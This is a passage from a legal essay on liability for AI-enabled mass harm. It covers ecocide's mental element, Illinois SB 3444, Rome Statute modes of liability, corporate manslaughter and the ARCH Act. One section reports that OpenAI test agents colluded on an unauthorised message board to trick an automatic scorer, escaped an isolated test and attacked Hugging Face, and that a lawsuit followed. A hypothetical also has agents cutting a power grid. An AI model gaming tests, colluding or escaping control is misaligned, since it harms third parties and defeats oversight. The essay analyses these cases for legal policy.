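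The ICC's judges have read those words strictly. In the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who commanded a militia, they required awareness that the result was virtually certain, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Ecocide as the Fifth International Crime* (2025) recounts. A risk of 5 per cent, or even 60 per cent, falls far short of this standard. The default therefore excludes most people who risk other people's lives, including those who know how likely the harm is.

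The drafters meant to exclude them. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller writes in *Skeptical Thoughts on the Proposed Crime of “Ecocide” (That Isn’t)* (Opinio Juris, 2021) that they overwhelmingly opposed recklessness because they thought the crimes too serious for a mental element so easy to prove.

### The 2021 definition of ecocide

The most developed proposal for a mass-harm crime without specific intent is ecocide, the severe destruction of the environment. The American biologist Arthur Galston coined the word in 1970, modeling it on "genocide", after the US military sprayed herbicides over forests and crops in Vietnam.

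Damage to nature is usually a by-product of pursuing something else, such as profit, as Killean points out in *Should Ecocide Be Added to the Rome Statute?*. Most AI developers whose products do harm are also pursuing some other goal, so ecocide is a closer model for them than genocide. Earlier drafts of the crime of ecocide differed widely on the mental element. Völkerrechtsblog's *Mens Rea and the Proposed Legal Definition of Ecocide* notes that the campaigner Polly Higgins and the lawyer Mark Gray wanted strict liability, while other drafts required direct intent and covered only acts in war.

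In late 2020 the Stop Ecocide Foundation, a campaign group, convened twelve lawyers, chaired by Philippe Sands and Dior Fall Sow, to write a definition of ecocide that states could add to the Rome Statute. The foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021) defines ecocide as "unlawful or wanton acts" that a person commits knowing there is a "substantial likelihood" that the acts will cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment.

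Under this definition, a prosecutor has to prove, among other things, that the accused knew how dangerous the act was. The panel considered the default mental element in Article 30 too narrow and chose "recklessness or dolus eventualis" instead. *Dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental European law, applies to someone who foresees a harm as possible and accepts it.

The act must also be wrongful, since building houses and roads can cause severe and lasting damage too. An act is wrongful if it breaks national or international law, or if it is "wanton", which the panel defines as "reckless disregard for damage which would be clearly excessive" in relation to the expected social and economic benefits. The wantonness test covers destructive but legal acts.

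The panel wrote ecocide as a crime of endangerment, which is complete once someone knowingly creates the danger, even if no damage occurs. They compared it to genocide, which does not require that the group be destroyed.

A legislature could adapt this formula to AI by replacing environmental damage with mass death or injury. The chief executive in the example might still escape, because 5 per cent is probably not a "substantial likelihood". The ecocide formula requires the same likelihood however grave the damage would be. A better test for AI would be whether the risk was unjustified, given both its likelihood and the number of people it threatened.

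### Three criticisms and the replies

**Conflict with Article 30.** Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge "unless otherwise provided". The 2025 article in Völkerrechtsblog argues that this requirement makes ecocide incompatible with the Statute, but the exception allows a crime to have a different mental element. Vanuatu made this point when it proposed adding ecocide in 2024. Its commentary, printed in the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2024), adds that other provisions already depart from the default. A commander can be guilty because he should have known what his troops were doing, and for some war crimes it is enough that the perpetrator knew his conduct "could result in death or serious injury".

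Vanuatu is right about the law. Heller makes a better criticism in Opinio Juris, that the panel used "knowledge" to mean something close to recklessness. He suspects its members did so because they knew how states felt about recklessness, and he expects states to notice. A statute on AI should call its standard by its ordinary name, because a judge who has to interpret "knowledge" strictly may read it as virtual certainty.

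Heller also thinks that prosecutors could almost never prove wantonness, because the accused would have to be aware that the damage was clearly excessive. A developer who sincerely overestimated a project's benefits would go free. Heller would rather drop this cost-benefit test. If states insist on one, he would ask whether a reasonable person would have known that the damage was excessive.

Vanuatu's draft goes part of the way towards this. Its commentary extends "reckless disregard" to people so indifferent to their duties that they never considered the damage. A chief executive who threw the memo away unread could not use her ignorance as a defence. But Heller's version is still clearer for AI, because the prosecutor would have to prove that she knew of the danger, and the court would decide for itself whether the danger was justified.

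That decision could be difficult. ICC Forum's *Why the IEP's Draft Definition of Ecocide Cannot Work* applies the panel's wording to the Nam Theun 2 dam in Laos. When completed in 2010, the dam provided 42 per cent of the country's generating capacity, but it also displaced more than 6,000 indigenous people, flooded forests and harmed life in the river. One question in the article is whether the benefits that count should be those to the government, the investors or the people who lost their homes. Two prosecutors could give opposite answers, and a builder could not know in advance which one would take the case.

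In a 2024 policy brief for the legal publisher TOAEP, Daniel Bertram reports the main reply, from the Canadian scholar Darryl Robinson, that without some test of wrongfulness the crime could cover ordinary conduct such as taking an intercontinental flight. Belgium and the European Union avoid the balancing by requiring that the conduct be unlawful. The EU's directive also treats licensed conduct as unlawful if the company obtained the licence by fraud or coercion.

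Requiring unlawfulness works where there are many detailed rules to break, as in environmental law. There are few rules on when a company may release a model, so for now an AI law that relied on unlawfulness alone would cover very little. If regulators begin to license models, the EU's rule on fraud would be worth copying because it would cover, for example, a developer who got approval by hiding the tester's memo.

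The balancing is also easier if the court compares the chief executive's decision with the available alternatives. Vanuatu's commentary says ecocide would not cover legal, beneficial and responsibly run activities that do less damage than the available alternatives. In the example, the alternative was to wait three months, so the chief executive should have to show what the public gained from having the model three months earlier, which is much less than what it gains from having the model at all.

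Winter (2023), in *Stop Ecocide International's Blueprint for Ecocide Is Compromised by Anthropocentrism*, finds a human-centred bias in almost every part of the panel's definition of ecocide. Governments decide what is unlawful, and the "wanton" test accepts severe destruction if people benefit enough. He believes the panel diluted the crime to please states and won't win them over anyway. Christina Voigt, a panel member, has replied that a purely nature-centred definition might have been less likely to be adopted.

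This is not a fault in a law on AI-enabled mass harm, because the victims are people. But weighing deaths against profits raises a similar worry. Killean suggests that some environmental harms, such as the extinction of a species, could be criminal whatever the benefit. An AI statute could likewise provide that commercial gain never justifies a serious risk of mass death, and let a court count as a benefit only the lives that the release was likely to save.

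### Where the ecocide proposal stands

On 9 September 2024, Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding the panel's definition to the Rome Statute as a fifth crime. The ICC's member states have discussed the proposal but not adopted it. They scheduled the 25th session of their Assembly for 30 November 2026 (Jimenez Martinez, 2026, *Governing Under Siege*).

*Criminalising Catastrophe* (Mehta, 2026) describes a rival plan to make "environmental destruction" a twelfth crime against humanity. The lawyer Christopher Lentz, writing in the same online debate as Killean in May 2026, counted 59 states open to including an environmental crime in a planned convention on crimes against humanity. That route might be easier politically, but a prosecutor would normally have to prove an attack on civilians, and pollution seldom involves one.

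Individual countries have moved faster. Belgium's ecocide law took effect on 1 September 2026, and two weeks later Croatia's government sent a bill to parliament, according to Stop Ecocide International's *Breaking News*. It is too early to know whether anybody will use them. Armenia, Ukraine and several other countries have had ecocide offences for longer, but ICC Forum found no reported convictions under them. These older laws are vague about the conduct and the required risk, so they are weak evidence of how a better definition would work.

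### Postericide and the risk of extinction

Postericide, McKinnon's proposed crime of endangering humanity's survival, also covers recklessness. A developer who knowingly risked everyone's life while hoping no one would be harmed could therefore be guilty of postericide, but not of omnicide, which *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* limits to intentional acts.

A prosecutor would only need to show that the act was of a type that starts or worsens a process leading to extinction, not that the particular act could have caused extinction. McKinnon compares this to drunk driving, where the police only have to prove that a driver was over the limit, and legislators set the limit using evidence about how often drunk drivers kill people.

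There are no such statistics for extinction. McKinnon argues that precise figures are unnecessary, borrowing a test from the philosopher Henry Shue. Under this test, once the probability of a loss is above some minimal level, we may ignore exactly how probable it is if the loss would be massive, preventing it would not be too burdensome, and we understand how it would happen and can see the conditions for it building up.

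In the example, this test would put more weight on the 4,000 possible deaths than on the 5 per cent. But it requires us to understand the mechanism, which is difficult for extinction by AI. In 2017, McKinnon put AI among the technological dangers for which there was much less evidence or reliable theory than for climate change. A legislature could reduce the problem by defining the dangerous type of conduct itself, for instance as releasing a model that has failed a specified safety test.

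Her account of recklessness has another weakness, because she describes the reckless person as conscious that the danger he creates is impermissible. Some developers may believe that building a very powerful model is permissible, and even the best way to protect humanity from less careful competitors. On her wording, a sincere belief like this might be a defence. Heller's reasonable-person test would avoid this problem too.

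The ecocide panel took the view that international criminal law has a precedent for a crime of endangerment. McKinnon disagrees, but the text of the Rome Statute supports the panel. The Statute already makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians or the environment, and the definition refers to launching the attack rather than to its results.

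### Illinois bill SB 3444

A law can also make recklessness the minimum level of fault for which a company is liable. Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. The bill would free developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms" on two conditions. The developer must not have caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly". It must also have published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before releasing the model.

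SB 3444's definition of critical harm is close to the one in the early print of New York's RAISE Act. It covers the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables through either a weapon of mass destruction or its own crime-like conduct. SB 3444 uses the term to limit developers' liability, whereas the New York text used it to restrict their conduct.

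OpenAI supports the bill. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said that approaches like this reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Another OpenAI representative testified against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework. The bill would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

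Developers have a reasonable case for some protection. In Case A a stranger committed mass murder, and a developer that had tested its model carefully could go bankrupt because of his crime. The bill also gives developers a reason to publish their safety methods, and it does not protect a company that knowingly takes an unreasonable risk.

The case against the bill is stronger, because the bill would deny compensation to the victims of ordinary carelessness. Recklessness is a sensible minimum for prison, but compensation usually requires only negligence. If the chief executive read the memo and released the model anyway, a court might find her company reckless and allow the families to sue, but the company could keep its protection if she carelessly left the memo unopened. Most of the 4,000 families would then get nothing, because the man who released the pathogen is unlikely to be able to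 pay them all.

The threshold could also make a company owe less for a larger disaster. Harm to 99 people is not "critical harm" unless property damage reaches $1 billion, so ordinary law applies and a careless developer can be liable. If one more person is hurt, the bill could protect the same developer.

The publication duties are light. The protocol must summarise how the developer tests for danger, but the bill does not require the model to pass any test. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details. Instead of meeting these duties directly, a developer with a substantially similar protocol can agree to follow the EU's safety requirements or give a federal agency access to its models for evaluation. A developer does not have to publish new documents if it does not reasonably foresee a material difference in risk from a model it has already evaluated.

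The bill has not become law. The legislative record in the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline several times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026, when the last deadline expired. The record shows no vote on the bill and no later action.

### Could an AI system's own intent count?

SB 3444 and California's SB 53 both refer to conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human did it. Most crimes have a mental element, so a court applying these laws has to decide what state of mind to imagine that human having. SB 3444 covers crimes of intent, recklessness or negligence. A disaster can therefore be a "critical harm" because the model's conduct was negligent, but the developer's own negligence does not make it liable for that harm.

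Ashton thinks that intent doesn't require a human brain and proposes legal definitions of it that a court could apply to software. Under his definitions, an algorithm directly intends a result if it acts in order to bring that result about. It indirectly intends a side effect if it predicts that the side effect will almost certainly follow from what it is trying to do. He considers indirect intent more useful because a system is more likely to do harm while single-mindedly pursuing a legitimate goal than by aiming at harm, and because a court would not have to work out exactly what the goal was.

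Software should be easier to judge than people in one respect, because an expert with access to a system may be able to check whether it predicted a result, while a jury can't look inside a defendant's head. Suppose the agents in Case B recorded a forecast that cutting the power would shut down hospital equipment, then cut the power. A human who did that would probably be guilty of a serious crime. If the agents made no such forecast, the court would have to ask what a human in their position would have known.

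But some systems make no explicit forecast. Ashton's example is programs that learn from rewards which action to choose, without modeling the action's consequences. If legal responsibility depended on what a system predicted, developers would also have a reason to build systems that predict less. A statute should therefore let the court ask what a careful human with the same information would have foreseen.

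An AI system's intent cannot replace the developer's. A person who helps someone else commit a crime is usually guilty only if there was a crime, and under present law an AI system cannot commit one. The system's intent is more useful as evidence about people. If a company had seen in tests that its AI agents planned to cut power lines, its managers could hardly claim they didn't know of the danger. Legislators can also include the system's intent in the conduct element, to distinguish a model that broke into a grid's controls from one that was merely running when the grid failed.

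### Does a lower mental element weaken the stigma?

One objection to all these proposals is that the gravest crimes should remain exceptional. People regard genocide as uniquely evil largely because its perpetrators set out to destroy a group. If a chief executive who ignored a memo received a similar label, it would become a weaker condemnation of those who meant to kill. Killean partly agrees. She thinks strict liability is hard to justify in international criminal law, which imposes severe penalties and heavy stigma.

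The objection justifies care in naming offences, but it does little to justify leaving reckless conduct unpunished. English law already gives different names to killings with different mental elements. An intentional killing is normally murder, while a reckless one may be manslaughter, and the existence of manslaughter does not make murder seem trivial.

A legislature could grade AI-enabled mass harm similarly. The gravest offence would cover people who mean to cause mass deaths or know that deaths are practically certain. An exception for justified risks would keep it from automatically covering Case C. A lesser offence would cover recklessness. Negligent companies could face fines and compensation claims, while any strict liability would lead only to compensation. Killean discusses similar grades for ecocide but thinks they may suit national law better than the ICC.

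Grading may lead prosecutors to settle for the lesser offence when they could have proved the graver one, particularly if the evidence of intent is hard to find among a company's internal messages. It also doesn't determine how severe the sentences should be. A person who kills thousands by knowingly taking an unreasonable risk may deserve a longer sentence than someone who deliberately kills one person, so the maximum penalty for the reckless offence should be high.

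The name of the reckless offence should describe what the person did, for example "reckless release of a dangerous AI system". The ecocide campaign chose a word that recalls genocide. Opinio Juris describes this as borrowing the older crime's symbolic power for an offence structurally closer to a crime against humanity. The word has helped win attention for the environment, but at trial, a name that recalls genocide could suggest to a jury that a chief executive accused of recklessness had wanted people to die.

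## Assigning responsibility when there is no single perpetrator

In the example of the tester's memo, one chief executive knew of the danger and decided to release the model anyway. In a large organisation, a prosecutor will seldom find that one person had both the knowledge and the authority to act on it. A tester may know that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, a sales manager may know that a suspicious customer has asked for access, and the executive who approves the release may know neither. If 4,000 people then died, each of the three could truthfully say that they had lacked either the knowledge or the power to prevent the deaths.

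Lawyers call this the "problem of many hands". International criminal law has had to deal with it since the Nuremberg trials, because carrying out a genocide normally takes many people.

### Ordering, assisting, common purpose and command

Articles 25 and 28 of the Rome Statute set out the modes of liability that the ICC can use. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) examines how they apply to crimes that involve AI.

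People can commit a crime alone, together or through somebody else. To convict people of committing a crime together, the ICC requires a common plan and an essential contribution from each person, without which the plan would have failed.

A person who orders or induces a crime is also responsible if someone then commits or attempts it. The inducement must have influenced the perpetrator, so a person who urges on someone already determined to kill is not liable for instigating the crime.

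A person can assist a crime from far away and long before it happens, so even the developer of a weapon could be guilty of assisting. Courts disagree about the mental element. In its judgment on the former Liberian president Charles Taylor, the Special Court for Sierra Leone held that the helper only has to know that they are assisting a crime. Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute is stricter and requires the helper to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, so it does not cover a supplier who only wants to be paid.

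Another clause, Article 25(3)(d), may cover that supplier. It applies to anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and knowing that the group intends the crime is enough. Coco thinks it could apply to technology company staff who maintain an AI system for a client they know is planning crimes, as the supplier's staff might in Case D.

Command responsibility, under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, makes a superior liable for crimes by subordinates under his effective control if he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. For a military commander, the prosecution must also show that he knew or should have known of the crimes. The doctrine suits large organisations, but liability is hard to prove against a distant leader. The ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2016 for crimes his militia committed in a neighbouring country. The appeal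 judges acquitted him in 2018, partly because they thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the limits on what he could do from abroad.

### State responsibility without a convicted individual

A state can be responsible for genocide even if no court has convicted anybody of it, as the International Court of Justice held in Bosnia's case against Serbia. The state is responsible if the perpetrators belonged to one of its organs, such as its army, or acted on its instructions or under its effective control. In Case D, the government would be responsible for what its army did with the targeting system, even if no officer stood trial.

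The judges found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent genocide. A state that knows, or should normally know, of a serious risk of genocide must use all means reasonably available to prevent it. It cannot excuse itself by showing that its efforts would have failed. The judges pointed out that several states together might prevent what none could prevent alone.

The same reasoning would be useful in Case B, where each company might argue that the grid would have failed even without its agents. But the court did not order Serbia to pay compensation, because it could not conclude that Serbia's efforts would have prevented the massacre. A drafter who copies this duty for AI companies should therefore specify what a company owes the victims if it breaches the duty and nobody can show that compliance would have saved them.

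### Four scenarios and the gap they leave

Coco tests the modes of liability on four invented scenarios, in which the human involvement ranges from a deliberate attack to a tolerated risk.

| Scenario | Most likely mode of liability | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the data of an enemy's targeting system so that it strikes hospitals and shelters | Committing the crime | A court might not accept that corrupting data is an "attack" |
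| A general deploys an autonomous weapon that has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it destroys a school | Committing the crime | He took a risk but did not intend the strike |
| An engineer at an intelligence agency designs an algorithm to promote posts that incite violence against a minority, and riots follow | Instigating | The rioters might have attacked anyway |
| An intelligence officer oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion, and the government detains them | Assisting | The officer may not have had the purpose of helping a crime |

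The general's liability depends on which court tries him. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians, but the ICC by default requires more than recklessness. Some scholars would say that he committed the crime through the weapon, as if it were an innocent person he had tricked. Coco replies that a weapon is an instrument, not a person, so the general committed the crime himself, like someone pulling a trigger. The choice between these views makes little difference, because the law treats him as a perpetrator under both.

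People working with the general can also be responsible. Suppose the general, a data analyst and an engineer shared a plan that was virtually certain to kill civilians. As part of it, the analyst hid the weapon's earlier mistakes and the engineer switched off its safeguards. All three would be guilty of committing the crime together.

In each of these scenarios, a person makes a choice that a court can judge. The law is much harder to apply when software does something that nobody chose. Instigators, helpers and commanders are responsible for somebody else's crime, and under present law a machine cannot commit one. If the agents in Case B cut the power without being told to, there is no crime for anyone to have assisted. Command responsibility also fails, because the agents are not human subordinates.

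Some scholars have suggested using a doctrine from the Yugoslavia tribunal, under which participants in a criminal plan are also liable for foreseeable crimes outside the plan. Coco is unpersuaded, because the doctrine isn't in the Rome Statute and still requires a crime. It would not help in Case B anyway, since the companies had no criminal plan.

Others propose punishing the AI system. Coco rejects this because punishment cannot work on a system that is unable to suffer or feel guilt. A more practical objection is that fining or deleting an agent would not compensate the families of the 300 patients and could let the companies present the matter as closed.

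A more promising change, which Coco mentions, is to treat command responsibility as a separate offence. A superior would then be guilty of failing in a duty rather than of sharing in a subordinate's crime, so it would matter less whether the subordinate was a person. An AI statute could make it an offence to deploy agents without reasonable means of monitoring and stopping them. It would have to define those means, because a manager can't be expected to anticipate every malfunction.

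### The ICC Prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes

On 3 December 2025 the ICC Prosecutor's office published a policy on crimes committed or facilitated by digital means. The American Society of International Law describes it as the first major policy by an international prosecuting authority on how new technologies affect its work.

In a policy on cyber-enabled crimes, the ICC Prosecutor treats the Rome Statute as technology-neutral. Digital Watch's *International Criminal Court (ICC) issues policy on cyber-enabled crimes* explains that the test is whether the elements of a crime are present, not which tools the accused used. The policy does not extend the court's jurisdiction, so hacking and fraud remain matters for national law unless they form part of an international crime or help somebody commit one.

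The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute*, published for consultation in March 2025, argued that ordinary interpretation of the statute is enough to cover crimes committed or facilitated by cyber means, without extending the crimes by analogy. It said the office was prepared to prosecute people who facilitate such crimes as well as those who commit them, but only in sufficiently grave cases. This interpretation has hardly been tested in court, and Digital Watch knew of no public ICC case that focused on cyber-enabled crimes.

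Technology-neutral wording is enough for Case D but not for Case B, where there is no guilty person. During the consultation, the *Position Paper* from a working group of the ICC Bar Association criticised the draft for saying too little about who is responsible when a system is partly autonomous or opaque, and asked for guidance on Articles 25 and 28. According to ASIL, the final policy recognises the need to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility, but that does not settle the question.

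The policy does serve as a warning to suppliers. Just Security's *Securing Justice for Cyber-Enabled International Crimes* says that employees of private companies can be responsible if they purposefully facilitate a crime, and advises firms that sell cloud storage or AI tools to armed forces to check for that risk. The think tank Chatham House adds that national courts should ordinarily handle these prosecutions where they can, which matters for companies because many national courts can convict them.

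### Companies, and Facebook in Myanmar

Article 25(1) of the Rome Statute limits the ICC's jurisdiction to "natural persons", so its prosecutor can charge an executive or an engineer but not their company. At the 1998 conference that adopted the Statute, France proposed including companies, but the delegates could not agree, partly because many countries' laws did not hold companies criminally liable.

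Other international courts and treaties have treated companies as possible defendants. In 2016 the Special Tribunal for Lebanon convicted a newspaper company of contempt of court and fined it. An African Union protocol of 2014 would let a regional court try companies for international crimes, but it has not taken effect because too few states have ratified it. Under the protocol, the court could attribute knowledge to a company even if the information is divided among its staff. An AI statute could copy that rule to cover companies like the one with the tester, the sales manager and the executive.

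Facebook's role in Myanmar shows what happens without such rules. In 2017 many people in Myanmar used the internet mainly through Facebook. The UN's investigative body for Myanmar reported in 2024 that the army had secretly run a network of Facebook pages, some apparently about celebrities and entertainment, that spread hatred of the Rohingya around the time of the clearance operations. In November 2018 Facebook admitted it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence.

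In *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the majority counted hate speech as part of the general context from which it inferred genocidal intent. The army is an organ of the state, so Myanmar was responsible for what soldiers posted as well as what they did in the villages. But Facebook could not have been a defendant, because only states can be parties to ICJ cases. Facebook was involved as a holder of evidence. The Gambia asked an American court for records of accounts that Facebook had deleted, and Facebook opposed much of the request.

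A prosecutor at the ICC would have had to charge individual employees. The engineer in Coco's third scenario is an easy case because he designed his algorithm to inflame people. Facebook's engineers had a commercial purpose, to keep people reading and clicking, even if hateful posts did well under their design. An employee who knew how the army was using the platform and kept supporting its accounts might be liable under Article 25(3)(d), but general knowledge that the platform was spreading hatred would probably not be enough.

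Rohingya refugees tried a civil claim instead, suing Facebook's parent company, Meta, in California in 2021 for more than $150 billion. A federal court dismissed the case. Myanmar owes compensation for the genocide, but no judgment so far requires Meta to pay anything, although its software helped the army reach its audience. Whether Meta should pay is a harder question, since it did not write the posts. A legislature that thinks it should will have to create that duty by statute.

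### Disputed claims about AI targeting in Gaza

Responsibility is also hard to assign when people formally make a decision but may not have really considered it. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the officers, the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, and reviewers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike.

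The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it did not use an AI system to identify or predict who was a militant, and that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said that its analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law.

If the officers are right, their commanders resemble the general in Coco's second scenario, because they knew the system made mistakes and relied on it anyway. A 20-second check would shift little of the responsibility from the commanders to the reviewer. If the army is right, the analysts chose the targets and the software only organised their files, so the law applies to them as it would to analysts using paper records. Neither account alone would prove genocide, an accusation Israel rejects.

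No court has decided between the two accounts. The 10 per cent figure is hard to judge without knowing how often human analysts made the same mistakes. Records of how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a name could probably narrow the dispute. A law on military AI could require armies to keep these records.

### The attack on Hugging Face and California's suit

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. OpenAI was running the agents in a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack.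 The most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

The incident resembles Case B, except that the agents all belonged to one company and nobody is known to have died. Looking for a single culprit among the agents would help little, because one organised a large share of the cheating, another found credentials for Hugging Face, and hundreds more joined within hours. Since the agents are software, the inquiry has to begin with the company that owned them. If they had been human employees, a prosecutor could have charged many of them, and a court would then have asked whether their employer was liable too.

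A court would mainly want to know whether OpenAI had taken proper precautions. Greenblatt and his colleagues did not examine this, because their agreement with the company limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under the state's laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. His case centres on precautions. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that the company deliberately left out safeguards during testing, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control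 of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. A company spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

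The claims are unproven, but public nuisance is a clever choice because the state has to show that the company's way of working endangers the public, without identifying a guilty employee or deciding what the agents intended. However, "nuisance" is a very general standard, so developers can't easily tell in advance how much monitoring is enough.

Suppose the agents had instead disabled a hospital's computers, and 20 patients had died. The ICC would have no role, since nobody attacked a civilian population or meant to kill. The families could sue OpenAI, and if they had to prove negligence, Bonta's allegations about missed warnings would be central to their case. Prosecutors could consider involuntary manslaughter charges, but they would need to show that an individual or the company had been criminally negligent.

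A company can be convicted of a crime even if no employee is. In 2020 the utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty in California to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter because a badly maintained power line had started a wildfire. Nobody went to prison, and the criminal fine was about $3.5 million, which does little to deter a large company. Victims had to seek compensation through a separate settlement.

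### Making users or developers criminally liable

The argument for punishing users is that they choose what a system does and are closest to the harm. This is easy to accept for the murderer in Case A but harder for users who meant no harm. Coco sets out two views of what the law should expect from them. One is that anyone who uses a powerful AI system should have an advanced understanding of how it works and behaves. The other is that this is an unreasonable burden, and that a court should ask only whether the user knew what effects to expect in the particular setting.

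The second view is fairer. A hospital manager can't inspect a model's weights, but she should know that an agent with access to the power supply might switch it off. Punishing users would still leave a large gap in responsibility. In Case B, the people who deployed the agents may have had no reason to think the agents could reach the grid.

Developers know more about their models and can fix a fault for every user at once. Florida is testing how far their criminal liability goes. According to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*, the state's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026. He accuses the company of facilitating a mass shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman allegedly used ChatGPT. The attorney general has also filed a civil suit, with claims including negligence and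 strict liability.

The criminal theory faces the problems Coco describes. The law on assistance usually requires the helper to know of the crime, and a developer may have finished its work months before a user decides to kill. Many engineers also contribute to a model, and most of them could not have stopped its release. If each of them risked prison for what a stranger did with the model, the most careful might be the first to leave.

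Lowering the mental element would make convictions easier. Coco notes that negligence could cover developers who fail to test properly, and that Christine Carpenter has suggested strict liability for "ultrahazardous" attacks that use AI. Either would depart greatly from international criminal law, which generally requires more than negligence.

Charging the company avoids some of these objections. English law used to require prosecutors to identify a senior person who was personally guilty before a company could be convicted of manslaughter. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing 193 people, the case against its operator collapsed because prosecutors could not identify such a person, although an inquiry had found carelessness at every level. Under a 2007 Act, the jury instead decides whether the way the company organised its activities was a gross breach of its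 duty of care, and whether senior management played a substantial part in that breach.

This test suits cases against AI developers because it lets a jury consider together what the tester, the sales manager and the executive did. But most of the companies convicted under the Act have been small or medium-sized, where it is easy to see what senior managers did, so a large AI company might be as hard to convict as the ferry operator. A conviction also punishes shareholders, who may have known nothing. Prosecutors should therefore still be able to charge an executive who knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

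### Strict liability along the chain of development

Victims can be compensated without anyone being found guilty. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for US states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models cause. It declares developing, training and releasing such models an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that American courts have long applied to work such as blasting with explosives.

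Catastrophic harm under the ARCH Act includes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, and significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Illinois's SB 3444 has a similar threshold but would shield many of the developers that the ARCH Act would hold liable.

The bill addresses shared responsibility through the "chain of development", which includes the frontier developer that trained the original model, any that later made material changes to its abilities, and any that released the weights. They are jointly and severally liable, meaning a victim can collect the full amount from any one of them. Suppose one frontier developer trains a model, another modifies it, and the model causes $2 billion in damage. The victims can claim all of it from the first developer, which can then recover a share from the second according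 to how much each contributed. If the second is bankrupt, the first bears the whole loss.

Under the bill, a developer could not defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously, contrary to its design, or with intentions of its own. This is the bill's clearest improvement on criminal law, where the same facts might leave nobody responsible. The developer also could not use contracts to shift the liability to its customers.

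The bill exempts ordinary users, businesses that deploy a model or build products on it, cloud providers and universities, unless they are frontier developers in the chain or under common control with one. The exemption applies only to claims under the ARCH Act, so a careless business could still be liable for negligence.

It is reasonable to make developers pay because they profit from the models and are better placed than a patient or a small business to test them and buy insurance. But strict liability would treat careful and careless developers alike once the harm had occurred. Supporters can answer that careful developers should have fewer disasters to pay for. That answer is weaker when a single disaster could bankrupt either kind of developer and the bill does not require them to carry insurance.

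The exemptions also create some odd results. A small firm that downloaded an open model and cheaply removed its safeguards would probably fall below the Act's training threshold of 10^26 operations, while the original developer could be liable for the result for five years if it was reasonably foreseeable. And if a power company connected an agent to its controls against the developer's advice, the developer could not recover a share of the damages from the company, because the bill allows such recovery only from other developers. A drafter could fix both problems by letting a developer recover from anyone who removed safeguards or ignored clear warnings, while letting victims collect from the developer first.

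In Case B, the failed grid would count as catastrophic harm, but the agents belong to several companies and may run on unrelated models. The rule on joint liability covers only developers who worked on the same model one after another, so the families would have to rely on the state's general law to divide the loss among developers of separate models. The bill should instead make every developer whose model materially contributed to the harm jointly liable, whether or not the models share a history.

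## Covering harm that is delayed or spread across many people

The victims in Case B are known, so the main dispute is over which companies should pay. In Case C, nobody can tell which deaths the model's advice caused, and some users may die long after following it. The Genocide Convention has a provision for slow destruction, although its drafters were thinking of ghettos and camps.

### Slow destruction under Article II(c)

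Article II(c) makes it an act of genocide to impose on a group "conditions of life calculated to bring about its physical destruction". Deliberate starvation is the clearest example. In 2004, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal confirmed in *Brđanin*, the case of a Bosnian Serb politician, that nobody has to die for this act to be committed. An army that cut off a town's food in order to kill a protected group there would have committed it even if a relief convoy arrived before anyone died.

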